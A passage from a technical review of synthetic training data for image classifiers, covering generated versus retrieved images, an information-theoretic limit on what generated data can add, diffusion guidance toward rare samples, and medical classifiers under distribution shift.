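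To separate the two causes, the researchers added noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This adds the generator's artefacts but keeps most of what the photograph shows. On aircraft, even the weakest treatment lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy barely changed until the noise strength reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But aircraft photographs treated at 0.5 made much better training data than images generated from captions, so artefacts explain only part of the shortfall. Even photographs treated strongly enough to damage the engines and wheels did better than the generated images, perhaps because they kept the composition of a real picture.

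The experiment measured accuracy on standard benchmarks and left robustness to later work, so it doesn't show whether generated or retrieved images help more on rare or shifted cases. Retrieval is also limited to images already in the collection. A caption search through two billion images yielded only 139,000 usable pictures of aircraft. Geng and colleagues suggest generating combinations that the collection lacks, but they didn't test this.

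### Newer generators, and generators without outside data

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and one might expect its successors to have caught up. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found the opposite. They took thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025, gave them the names of 200 ImageNet classes, and trained classifiers on nothing but the resulting images. They also trained object detectors on some of the same images. All the scores below come from tests on real photographs:

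| Source of the training images | Classification accuracy | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 11.9 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 3.1 |

The newer generators follow instructions better and make more attractive pictures, but given only a class name, they tend to produce a narrow range of polished examples. A classifier trained on real photographs recognises these images easily, but a classifier trained on the generated images does badly on real photographs. The generated images differ from real ones more in texture than in shape. Converting every image to a depth map, which keeps shapes and discards surface detail, narrowed the gap between real and generated training data.

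These generators work on compressed images, and compression alone loses some detail. Compressing real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and then decompressing them lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%. When the images contained only fine detail, the same process lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 37.6%.

Detailed captions helped considerably, especially with the newer generators. But a language model wrote those captions from the real training photographs, so someone with no photographs of the missing case couldn't do the same. Newer generators may also be more useful as a supplement to real data than these results suggest, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on generated images alone. Geng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Burg and colleagues, which found that retrieved images were a better supplement than generated ones when real data were scarce, but that the two did equally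 well when all of ImageNet was available.

*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) removed the outside photographs and trained each generator only on the classifier's own training set. Across six datasets, four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier, the generated images sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where a ConvNeXt-V2 network rose from 41.9% to 66.4% with eight generated images for each real one. ResNet-18, which already scored 76.7% on the same data, reached 77.1% at best. On a set of skin images, adding one diffusion model's output lowered a classifier's score from 77.6% to 72.6%.

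Part of the 24-point increase, which required no new data, comes from longer training, since adding eight generated images per real one meant about nine times as many updates. Adding the same number of randomly cropped, flipped and otherwise altered copies of the real images achieved most of the largest gains. The generators still had some advantage over the copies. With one added image per real one, ConvNeXt-V2 reached 51.4% with the best generator and 46.6% with altered copies.

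### The argument that generated data cannot add information

There is a general argument for expecting retrieval to win. It goes like this:

1. The generator learned about the world only from its training data.
2. Its samples depend on the world only through the generator.
3. The samples therefore carry no more information about the world than the training data did.
4. A learner can't do better with less information.
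5. So training on the samples can't beat training on the data.

The step from the first two premises to the third is a theorem, the *data processing inequality*. Write W for the facts about the world, D for the training data, G for the generator and S for its samples. The premises describe a chain, W → D → G → S, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate neighbour. The *mutual information* I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces one's uncertainty about A. The inequality is then

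I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that D and S jointly hold about W in two ways:

I(W; D, S) = I(W; D) + I(W; S | D) = I(W; S) + I(W; D | S)

Once D is known, the samples S add no information about W, so I(W; S | D) is zero. The chain rule then gives I(W; D) = I(W; S) + I(W; D | S). The last term can't be negative, so I(W; S) can't exceed I(W; D). The random noise that starts each sample doesn't change this bound, because it is independent of W.

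Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, give a version for estimating a single number θ, such as an average. It uses *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely data can pin θ down. For N independent measurements with standard deviation σ, the Fisher information about their mean is N/σ². If each real example carries information I₁, then N real examples carry N · I₁, and no number of samples from a generator trained on them can carry more. A lemma follows for *unbiased* estimates, meaning those that are right on average. Any unbiased estimate θ̂ made from the real data plus any amount of generated data satisfies

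Var(θ̂) ≥ 1 / (N · I₁)

The same limit applies to the real data alone. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) proves that the samples add no information about θ beyond what the real data provide. The probability of seeing both the real data and the samples is the probability of the real data, which depends on θ, times the probability of the samples given the real data, which doesn't.

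Suppose a laboratory has 25 measurements with a standard deviation of 10. Their average has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2. The laboratory fits a bell curve to them and draws a million new values. The average of the million will almost equal the average of the 25, which is still typically about 2 away from the true value. If the laboratory treated the million values as measurements, it would report a standard error of 0.01.

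### Testing the premises

The theorem is sound, so the dispute is about whether real projects fit its premises, and whether less information really means worse results.

The first premise often holds for the generator, but the inequality then limits the samples only to what the *generator's* data contained, which is usually far more than the downstream model has seen. The two experiments above are therefore useful together, because Geng and colleagues gave the downstream model access to the generator's photographs, while Kua and Song withheld them from both models. When a company keeps its generator's training data private, as many do, generated images may be the only way to access what the data contained.

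Information can also enter after the generator has finished learning. A prompt may describe an accident that the training data never showed, and a simulator supplies the laws of physics. A program that checks answers can discard the wrong ones. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, add such an outside signal E to the inequality. For a downstream model M trained with its help,

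I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; E | D)

The extra term is the information about the world that the signal adds to what was in the data. It can be small. A checker that accepts one candidate in 100 supplies at most 0.08 bits per candidate, so it has to check a great many, as happens in verification experiments with language models. The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a model that judged written answers by criteria it had inferred, then trained repeatedly on its own judgments. It accepted fewer of the same answers each round, until it rejected nearly all of them.

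By this standard, Geng and colleagues' generated images weren't limited to what LAION-2B contained either. A language model wrote the captions and CLIP filtered the results, and both could have added outside information. The generated images still did worse than the retrieved real images, so outside information can make improvement possible, but it doesn't make it likely.

The fourth premise is the weakest because mutual information doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. For example, the product of two large primes determines both of them, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Epiplexity, a measure proposed by language model researchers, is meant to capture what a learner with limited computation can extract.

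The CLIP encoder in the retrieval experiment had already trained on LAION-2B, the source of the retrieved aircraft photographs. Fine-tuning on those photographs still raised accuracy from 64.9% to 82.7%. This time, the relevant photographs had been picked out, labelled with the right class names and used repeatedly. Generated images could in principle help in the same way, by presenting old information in a form that the learner can use. Kua and Song's weaker classifiers may have benefited like this, although their longer training makes it hard to tell.

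### When a bias helps

An estimate can also improve without new data if it accepts some bias, since the lemma covers only unbiased estimates. Take the 25 measurements again. Their average has an expected squared error of 4. Suppose the laboratory had a guess in mind before measuring, and the guess is off by 2. Averaging the guess and the measured value with equal weight gives an expected squared error of

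0.5² · 4 + 0.5² · 2² = 2

which is half as much. If the guess is off by 6 instead, the error becomes 0.5² · 4 + 0.5² · 6² = 10, and the laboratory would have done better to ignore it.

A generator can serve as the guess. Huang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion and used its output to estimate how the molecule's energy fluctuates. The estimates were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation. Since the generator had no other data, the researchers conclude that it smoothed out chance features of the short simulation but introduced some bias. Generating more than about 4 nanoseconds of motion brought no further improvement. More samples remove random sampling error, but not the errors in the generator itself. All four generators in this comparison learned from the same short simulation, so the gain might have been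 different with another one.

Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, similarly find that generating more events than one started with can improve statistical significance, but not the resolution of the measurements. If the information hasn't changed, a real improvement presumably depends on assumptions built into the generator. Without good assumptions, the apparent improvement could be false precision, as with the million values.

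Whether a helpful bias counts as outside information depends partly on how the term is defined. Dale and colleagues regard added data as a way of encoding prior knowledge. Adding rotated copies of each image, for instance, encodes the assumption that orientation doesn't matter. That holds for galaxies but not for the digits 6 and 9, and the rotated copies don't show whether it holds for a given dataset. A neural generator's assumptions are harder to inspect. Kua and Song acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of repeating the training set from the effect of passing it through a network with built-in biases about images.

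Several papers try to work out how much generated data to use. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, treat it as *regularisation*, a standard name for pulling a model toward a simpler or more plausible answer so that it doesn't fit the noise in a small dataset. Training minimises

(1 − λ) · (average loss on real data) + λ · (expected loss on generated data)

As λ rises from 0, the model depends less on the accidents of the real sample but inherits more of the generator's mistakes. Test error therefore falls and then rises again, a pattern that the researchers also found on small photographs and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. For one family of regression models they derive the best number of generated examples, up to a constant factor:

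M* ∝ (1 + σ²/d)^a · N^(1−a)

Here N is the number of real examples, σ² is the noise in their labels, d is the discrepancy between the generator and the truth, and a is between about 0.22 and 0.25, depending on the model. With 16 times as much real data, the best number of generated examples grows only eight- or ninefold, so their share of the training data should shrink. The best number also rises with label noise and falls as the generator gets less accurate.

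Kua and Song derive an upper limit on test error with a similar trade-off. The limit rises with the mismatch between real and generated images and falls as the training set grows. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger measured mismatch tended to help less, as the limit implies. But it can't predict whether a generator will help at all. For their best generator on CIFAR-10, with one generated image per real one, the mismatch adds at least 0.03 to the limit. Leaving aside constants and the terms that they couldn't evaluate, the extra data lowers it by at most about 0.008 at 95% confidence. Those two terms imply that the images shouldn't help, yet three of the four classifiers improved by about three to four points.

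Papers disagree somewhat about what makes a good generated set. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear models that the set's covariance matters, meaning how the features vary and which of them vary together, but that its average doesn't have to match that of the real data if the mix includes enough real data. Choosing generated images to match the covariance of real ones did as well as or better than several other selection methods, including with deep networks. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, 2025) considers classifiers with only a few real examples. Its result favours generated examples that the model responds to much as it does to the real ones, but that are varied enough to keep its answers stable for nearby inputs.

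These results are less useful for missing cases, because most of them assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the real training data. Matching the covariance of common cases could even mean discarding the unusual images that one wanted. Nguyen and colleagues' conditions on the generated examples apply only in regions that already contain real ones. Shidani and colleagues extend their theory to a shifted target, where generated target data supplement real data from elsewhere, but the generator then has to resemble a target for which real examples are scarce, so it needs information about what that target looks like. When generated examples improve a model on cases that its training data lacked, we should therefore ask what information came from outside that data.

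## Steering an image generator toward rare samples

*Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) introduced *minority guidance*, which makes a trained diffusion model produce more of the images that are rare in its training data. The method doesn't require anyone to label the rare images. It uses no information beyond the generator and its training set, so any benefit has to come from the steering. Later methods steer with an outside image encoder or with the classifier that will train on the images.

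### Why denoising favours common samples

At each sampling step, a diffusion model in effect estimates the clean image behind a noisy one. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, weighted by their probability. Suppose an "image" is a single number, which is +1 with probability 0.95 and −1 with probability 0.05, and there is so much noise that the observation is uninformative. The best estimate is then

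0.95 · (+1) + 0.05 · (−1) = 0.9

If the true value is +1, the squared error is 0.01. If it is −1, the squared error is 3.61.

With somewhat less noise, the best estimate can still be closer to the common value than to the rare one. Suppose ᾱₜ = 0.5 in the noising formula and the observation is −0.71, exactly where −1 would put it on average. This observation is about 7 times as likely under −1 as under +1, but +1 was 19 times as likely to begin with, so the best estimate is +0.44. With even less noise, at ᾱₜ = 0.8, the equivalent observation gives a nearly correct estimate of −0.99.

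Um and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs of faces. After heavy noising and one denoising step, common faces kept features such as their pose, while unusual faces lost their distinctive features and gained common ones.

A perfect sampler would still produce −1 in 5% of samples, because its later steps can correct the early estimates. But anyone who wanted only the rare value would have to discard 19 out of 20 samples, and real samplers can do worse. *Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) used a dataset of two concentric circles, one with a tenth as many points as the other. Ordinary sampling produced points on the rarer circle even less often than they occurred in the data.

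### From reconstruction error to guidance

The reconstruction error can serve as a measure of rarity. One takes a clean image x₀, adds noise up to a chosen step t, and computes the model's best estimate of the original:

x̂₀ = (xₜ + (1 − ᾱₜ) · s(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

Here s is the score that the network has learned. The *minority score* is the average distance between the original and the estimate:

l(x₀) = E[ d(x₀, x̂₀) ]

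The distance d can be squared error or a measure of visual similarity. One noisy copy of each image is usually enough. In the example above, the common value scores 0.01 and the rare one 3.61. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, high-scoring faces often have glasses or hats.

This score applies to finished images, but guidance has to act on unfinished ones. Um and colleagues therefore score the training images, sort them into levels from most common to rarest, and train a classifier to predict the level from a noisy version of the image. They then use *classifier guidance*, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced in 2021 for generating images of a chosen class. It follows from Bayes' rule. For a rarity level l,

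∇ log p(x | l) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(l | x)

since p(l) doesn't depend on x. The diffusion model estimates the first term and the classifier supplies the second. The sampler replaces the ordinary score with

ŝ(xₜ, t, l) = s(xₜ, t) + w · ∇ log p(l | xₜ)

where the gradient is with respect to xₜ and w sets the strength. Ideally, the samples would follow a density proportional to p(x) · p(l|x)^w. If the classifier gives the rare level a probability of 0.9 for −1 and 0.1 for +1, then w = 2 raises the share of −1 from 5% to

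0.05 · 0.9² / (0.05 · 0.9² + 0.95 · 0.1²) = 81%

Real samples only approximate this density, as with classifier-free guidance.

### Samplers without the extra classifier

Training the classifier is expensive. Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, put the cost at 40 GPU-days for ImageNet images only 64 pixels wide. Their version uses the generator twice instead. At a given step it estimates the clean image x̂₀, adds noise to that estimate, and denoises it again to get a second estimate, x̃₀. If the two differ a lot, the image taking shape is probably a rare one, so the sampler moves in the direction that increases the difference:

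xₜ₋₁ ← xₜ₋₁ + w · σₜ² · ∇ d(x̂₀, x̃₀)

Treating x̃₀ as a constant when computing the gradient cuts the time per image from 2.65 to 1.75 seconds with little loss of quality. The factor σₜ², the variance of the noise the sampler adds at each step, weakens the guidance toward the end of sampling, when the sampler is refining details. Precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) was 0.87 with this weakening schedule, compared with 0.56 with constant guidance.

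Um and Ye avoid pushing the unfinished image directly toward low probability, although that might seem simpler. A noisy image may be improbable only because it contains the wrong kind of noise, and steering toward such images can produce an unrealistic result.

Boost-and-Skip needs no guidance gradient. It starts from noise with a larger variance than usual, γ² instead of 1, and skips the first few steps. If the data follow a bell curve with variance σ₀², and the sampler starts where the signal fraction is ᾱ, the variance of the output is

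σ₀² + ᾱ · σ₀⁴ · (γ² − v) / v², where v = 1 + ᾱ(σ₀² − 1)

With σ₀² = 4, ᾱ = 0.1 and γ² = 4, the variance rises from 4 to about 6.6, and the share of samples more than 6 from the centre rises from 0.27% to 1.9%. Without the skipping, ᾱ would be almost zero and the extra variance would have almost no effect. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, the method took 65% less time than self-guidance and used less than a quarter as much peak memory.

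Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, go back to an ordinary classifier of image classes, but reverse its gradient. This moves a sample of class y away from the images that the classifier finds most typical of y. To keep the sample from leaving the class altogether, a second term pulls the predicted clean image back toward it. The centre of each sampling step, μ, becomes

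μ − a · σₜ² · N(∇ log p(y | xₜ)) + b · σₜ² · N(∇ log p(y | x̂₀))

where N rescales each gradient and a and b set the strengths. A 2022 method by Sehwag and colleagues also reversed the gradient, but it needed a separately trained network to keep the images realistic. Singh and colleagues came close to its *recall*, the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, with better image quality and no new training. However, they measured recall against ImageNet as a whole, so the results show wider coverage without showing how much of it consists of rare images. They chose a and b by experimenting on a single class.

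### Whether the images are rarer

Um and colleagues tested minority guidance on several image collections, including faces, bedrooms and brain scans. They measured, among other things, the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbours. They also compared the generated images with the rarest real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a neural network's feature space. On brain scans, where the rare cases show degenerative disease, FID fell only from 21.7 to 19.7, though recall rose from 0.37 to 0.47.

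The improvement on faces was much larger, but it depends on the definition of rarity. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, argue that the earlier samplers only find what is unusual for one generator. They use DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million varied images, to judge rarity instead. For an encoder f, they add up the logarithms of the singular values σᵢ of its Jacobian, which describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in the image:

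JS(x) = Σ log σᵢ(J_f(x))

Low values indicate images that are unusual for the encoder. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the images with low values include many ostriches and stealth aircraft. Park and Um guide the sampler toward low values. In some settings, they start only after the first fifth of the steps, because the early estimates of the clean image are too blurry for the encoder.

The table compares FID (lower is better) on CelebA under the two definitions. The first column of results comes from Um and Ye, and the second from Park and Um. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

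| Sampler | Distance to faces far from their neighbours | Distance to faces that are unusual for DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 75.4 | 12.1 |
| Minority guidance | 27.3 | 58.3 |
| Self-guidance | 18.6 | 61.8 |
| DINOv2 guidance | – | 8.5 |

The samplers that do best by the first standard do far worse than ordinary sampling by the second. This is partly because Park and Um chose the reference faces with the same score that steers their sampler. Neither standard measures what is rare where the downstream model will be used, so a low distance is weak evidence that the images will be useful for training.

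### Whether a classifier improves

Um and Ye also trained a classifier to predict 40 attributes of CelebA faces. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.746 with real photographs alone, 0.742 with 50,000 ordinary generated faces added, and 0.757 with 50,000 self-guided faces added instead. Steering therefore helped slightly on test faces from the same distribution as the training set. An existing classifier labelled the generated faces, and it may have mislabelled some of the unusual ones.

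Park and Um report an F1 score of 0.775 using only 30,000 faces, but this may not be comparable with the other F1 scores. Theirs equals the harmonic mean of the classifier's mean precision and mean recall. The other scores are each about 0.013 below the corresponding harmonic mean, as would be expected if F1 were calculated for each attribute and then averaged. Calculating every score from mean precision and mean recall gives 0.759 for real data, 0.770 for self-guidance and 0.775 for DINOv2 guidance.

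### Steering by the classifier's uncertainty

The images that help a classifier most may be those it is unsure about, whether or not they are rare. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, measured this uncertainty by the *entropy* of the classifier's predictions:

H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) · log p(y|x)

An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.06. At each sampling step, the method adds ω · ∇H to the generator's score, where H is the entropy and ω sets the strength of the steering. The generator is also conditioned on the class name, which is meant to keep the image in the right class.

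They tested this on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of between 5 and 1,280 photographs each. They first trained a classifier on the real photographs, then generated enough images to bring every class to 1,300, and retrained from scratch on both. The generator was a ready-made one that accepts a photograph as well as text. This helps when a class name is ambiguous or misleading. Given "carpenter's plane", for example, the generator drew wooden aeroplanes. The table shows validation results as the researchers added each part of the method:

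| How they steered the generator | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, classes with under 20 photographs | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 59.5% | 50.7% | 18.5 |
| + a real photograph of the class | 60.0% | 49.5% | 14.2 |
| + random deletion of some of the photograph's features | 60.2% | 54.8% | 13.6 |
| + uncertainty guidance | 65.7% | 57.7% | 21.4 |
| + "hardness" guidance instead | 57.7% | 56.6% | 10.8 |

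Uncertainty guidance produced the best classifier but the worst FID. Hardness guidance, which favours images far from the class average in the classifier's feature space, had the best FID but the lowest overall accuracy. A sampler's FID is therefore a poor guide to how useful its images are for training.

On the test set, accuracy for the rarest classes was 50.3% with images generated from class names alone and 59.1% with the full method. An earlier classifier that used the same loss function for imbalanced data, but no generated images, reached 32.1%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require steering, and some may come from other changes in training. Filling half of each batch with generated images raised overall accuracy by nearly four points. The method helped less when it started from a stronger classifier that used CLIP. Accuracy for the rarest classes rose from 59.3% to 64.3%,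 but it fell slightly for the most common classes, and overall accuracy stayed at about 77%.

We can't compute what share of the gap was closed here, because the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on a balanced set of real photographs. The outside information came mainly from the generator, since a class with only five photographs in ImageNet-LT may be common on the web.

Long-tailed tests change how many images of each kind there are, without necessarily introducing new kinds. Some researchers also test classifiers under a distribution shift. In one test, *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification* (2026) trains a classifier on five photographs of each bird species, then tests it on birds against different backgrounds.

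Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' second kind of test is closer to this. It uses NICO++, which contains 60 classes of animals and objects in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. Some combinations of class and setting have no training photographs. For these, the researchers gave the generator a prompt naming the class and setting, along with a photograph of the class in another setting. Accuracy on the worst combination was 35.0% with ordinary training on real data, 32.7% with images generated from text prompts alone, and 49.2% with the full method. The best method without generated images reached 43.3%. Average accuracy stayed at about 85%, so the improvement would not have been visible in an overall score.

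### Deliberate practice

A classifier's uncertainties change as it learns, so images that were difficult at the start may be of little use later. In the follow-up paper *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) generate images throughout training. They first train the classifier on an ordinary generated set until its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving. They then use its current uncertainty to generate a new batch, add the batch to the set, and continue training. For "school bus", the early batches contained odd colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

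The classifier trained only on generated images, but the method still needed real labelled photographs (50,000 for the full ImageNet) to determine when to generate more. With the same number of training steps, 640,000 steered images led to higher accuracy than 13 million unsteered ones. Each steered image took 1.82 times as long to generate, but that increase is small compared with the twentyfold reduction in the number of images.

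The experiments also covered several shifted versions of ImageNet. For these, the table uses the best earlier result with unsteered images as the baseline, because there is no classifier trained without generated images. It replaces the oracle with a classifier trained on 1.3 million real ImageNet photographs.

| Test set (accuracy in %) | 64 million unsteered images | 9.1 million from deliberate practice | Real photographs | Share of the gap closed |
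|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 54.0 | 55.1 | 82.6 | 4% |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 46.0 | 49.3 | 70.9 | 13% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers get wrong | 9.4 | 13.4 | 29.4 | 20% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 32.4 | 36.0 | 32.5 | not meaningful |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 52.5 | 57.2 | 44.6 | not meaningful |

Steering closed only 20% of the gap on the difficult photographs, and a smaller share on ordinary ones. These shares are rough because the unsteered result comes from a different study with a different training setup.

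The classifier did better on drawings and art than the one trained on real photographs, probably because the generator had learned from drawings and art as well as photographs. In the 2023 experiments, a similar generator mostly drew cartoon-like toucans when given only the bird's name. On ImageNet-R, training on unsteered images already beat training on real photographs by 7.9 points, and deliberate practice added another 4.7, so most of the advantage came from the generator's training data.

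### Changing the generator's training instead

All of these methods leave the generator as it is, so they can only bring out what it has already learned. If it has never learned to draw a rare class properly, steering may just produce more bad images. The two training losses that Chen and colleagues use for classes such as "red wine" address this problem. The first, which pulls together the predictions with and without the class label c, is

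(t/T) · ‖ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t)‖²

The factor t/T, where T is the total number of steps, makes the loss strongest in the early denoising steps, when images of different classes that start from the same noise still look similar.

Chen and colleagues apply the second loss, which keeps the samples varied, only to representations computed without class labels. If labels were used, the network could reduce this loss by separating the classes while images within each class remained nearly identical. The first loss then passes the added variety on to images generated with a label.

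This approach requires training the generator, for 900,000 steps in the main ImageNet example, whereas guidance works with an existing one. It also targets rare classes, while minority guidance can find rare variations that have no label. The two could be combined. The evidence for the new losses is about image quality and variety, and the feedback experiments give reason to doubt that improving those measures will always improve the classifier.

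### Artefacts and wrong labels

Low-density regions contain faulty images as well as valid rare ones. For example, the generator will probably reconstruct a face with three eyes badly, which gives it a high minority score. Suppose 2% of a generator's images are faulty and 5% of the valid ones are rare, so that valid rare images make up 4.9% of the total. If a sampler selects every unusual-looking image, 29% of its selection will be faulty (2 / (2 + 4.9)).

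*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, a 2025 paper, used minority guidance to plan routes through a maze. The guidance found routes that the ordinary planner missed, but it also tended to produce routes that weren't feasible. Moving each unfinished route back toward nearby valid ones reduced this problem. Such errors are easy to detect in a maze by checking whether a route passes through a wall, but an implausible tumour in a generated image may be much harder to spot.

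Uncertainty guidance has a similar weakness, since a classifier's uncertainty can be high because an image is a useful borderline case or because it shows nothing recognisable. In the deliberate-practice experiments, accuracy rose with the strength of the guidance and then fell, probably because the images included harmful outliers. Guidance can also make labels wrong. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues steered toward a high classification loss, which favours images that the classifier rates as unlikely to belong to the intended class. With strong enough guidance, images labelled "African chameleon" could no longer show chameleons.

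*GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) filters generated images before training. It first finds the real training images to which the classifier gives the lowest probability of being in the correct class. It then uses a language model to vary their captions and generates new images from the new captions. For each new image, it computes how the classifier's score for the intended class responds to changes in each pixel, at three points during training. If this gradient varies little between the three points, the image is treated as an outlier, because Li, Chen and colleagues reason that the gradient for a valid image starts large and shrinks as the classifier learns.

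On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.4% with real images alone, 88.6% with unselected generated images and 90.1% with the full method. On flowers, the corresponding accuracies were 87.4%, 89.0% and 91.0%. The filter added between 0 and 0.9 points across six datasets, so more of the improvement came from choosing which real images to vary and from varying their captions.

*Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification*, a 2026 paper on skin lesions, limits possible errors by generating only the lesion and keeping the surrounding skin from a real photograph. It then uses an OOD detector to select a fixed fraction of the generated images in each class. This rule is crude because the generator may produce many more faulty images for one class than for another.

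Filtering out faulty images can also remove the valid rare ones that the generator was steered to produce. In the example above, a filter that removed 80% of the faulty images and 20% of the valid rare ones would reduce the faulty share from 29% to 9%. If it removed 60% of the valid rare ones instead, the faulty share would be 17%, and only 40% of the valid rare images would remain. Li and colleagues designed their filter to remove out-of-distribution images and tested it on in-distribution photographs, where losing a strange but valid image matters little. A filter for missing cases needs an independent way to tell a strange image from a wrong one, such as an expert's judgement or a physical rule.

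## Image classifiers in a new hospital or habitat

Several things can change at once when an image classifier is used in a new hospital. The laboratory may stain tissue differently, the scanner may be a different make, and the patients may be older or more often male. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tried to prepare classifiers for such changes by training them partly or entirely on images from diffusion models. They tested this on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The generator's training data included images from the new location only in the skin experiment, so comparing the three experiments gives some idea of how much including such images matters.

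### Conditioning on the diagnosis and the patient

The researchers conditioned their generators either on the diagnosis alone or on the diagnosis plus an attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's sex. Hospitals often have many more images than experts have time to label. For images without a diagnosis, the researchers set the diagnosis input to zeros, so the generator could still learn from the images' appearance.

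The researchers kept each diagnosis as common in the generated images as in the real data, but requested every value of the attribute equally often. In one skin experiment, the labelled data contained 8,972 images of women and 115 of men, and the generator produced both in equal numbers. They then trained a classifier on a mix of real and generated images, choosing the proportions based on its performance on validation data.

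Ktena and colleagues' 2023 preprint uses a simple model to show why mixing real and generated images can help. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, but a sample of six patients includes none of them, which happens 26% of the time. A generator that shows the condition in half its images also gets the rate wrong. But a training set of 60% real and 40% generated images has the correct rate of 20%. Finding that mix requires some idea of the true rate, for example from validation data.

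Their theory also assumes that images of a given diagnosis and patient group look the same in the training data and the target data, and that only the proportions differ. This is reasonable when the training data has too few men, but less so for a new hospital, where the same disease can look different with another stain or scanner.

| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
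| Labelled data | 302,436 image patches from three hospitals | 201,055 X-rays from one database | 16,530 cases from Hawaii and California |
| Unlabelled images for the generator | 1.8 million from the same hospitals | None | Images from the US, Australia and Colombia |
| Generated share of the classifier's training data | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| New location | Another hospital | A second database | Australia |
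| Reported gain there | 7.7 points in accuracy | 5.2% in average AUC | 63.5% in sensitivity to high-risk conditions |

The tissue classifier predicted whether a patch of lymph node contained breast cancer that had spread. It did best when the researchers also changed the colours of the generated images at random. The preprint reports a gain of 7.7 percentage points, and the published version reports a relative improvement of 48.5%. These figures can't both describe the same change in accuracy, because the baseline accuracy would then have been about 16% on a test where guessing scores 50%. They would agree if 48.5% were the relative fall in the error rate, from about 16% to 8%.

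A more useful comparison is with a classifier trained on real images with the same random colour changes, and the improvement over that was only 3.2%. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain tissue, so changing the colours already prepares the classifier for much of what is different at a new one.

Generated images helped more when labels were scarce. When two of the three training hospitals had only one labelled image, combining generated images with colour changes raised accuracy at new hospitals by about 24 points. With 1,000 to 10,000 labelled images, the gain was about 10 points. However, the generator had learned from 1.8 million unlabelled images that the baseline classifier never used, and some other way of using them might have helped as much.

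For the X-rays, the researchers measured AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Average AUC over five conditions rose 5.2% on the second database, and the difference between men and women shrank 44.6%. The gain was largest for an enlarged heart, at 21.1%, and marginal for collapsed lung tissue.

In the experiment with 115 images of men, the skin classifier's *sensitivity*, the share of high-risk cases it caught, rose by 27.3% on American images and 63.5% on Australian ones. The shortage of images of men mattered more on the Australian test, where more than half of the images showed men. Only one of the paper's two versions treats hives as high-risk, but both report the same gains.

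The generator was trained on few images of some conditions, including fewer than 50 of melanoma. Dermatologists reviewed 488 generated images covering eight conditions and considered half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the intended one 56% of the time, compared with 54% for a different group of dermatologists diagnosing real photographs. The labels of the usable images therefore seem only about as reliable as a dermatologist's diagnosis from a real photograph.

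None of the three experiments included an oracle, so we can't compute the share of the gap closed.

### Whether the generator needs to see the target

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) argues that generated data can't systematically fix a distribution shift without outside information about the target. It attributes Ktena and colleagues' success to such information, including unlabelled images from the place where the classifier would be used.

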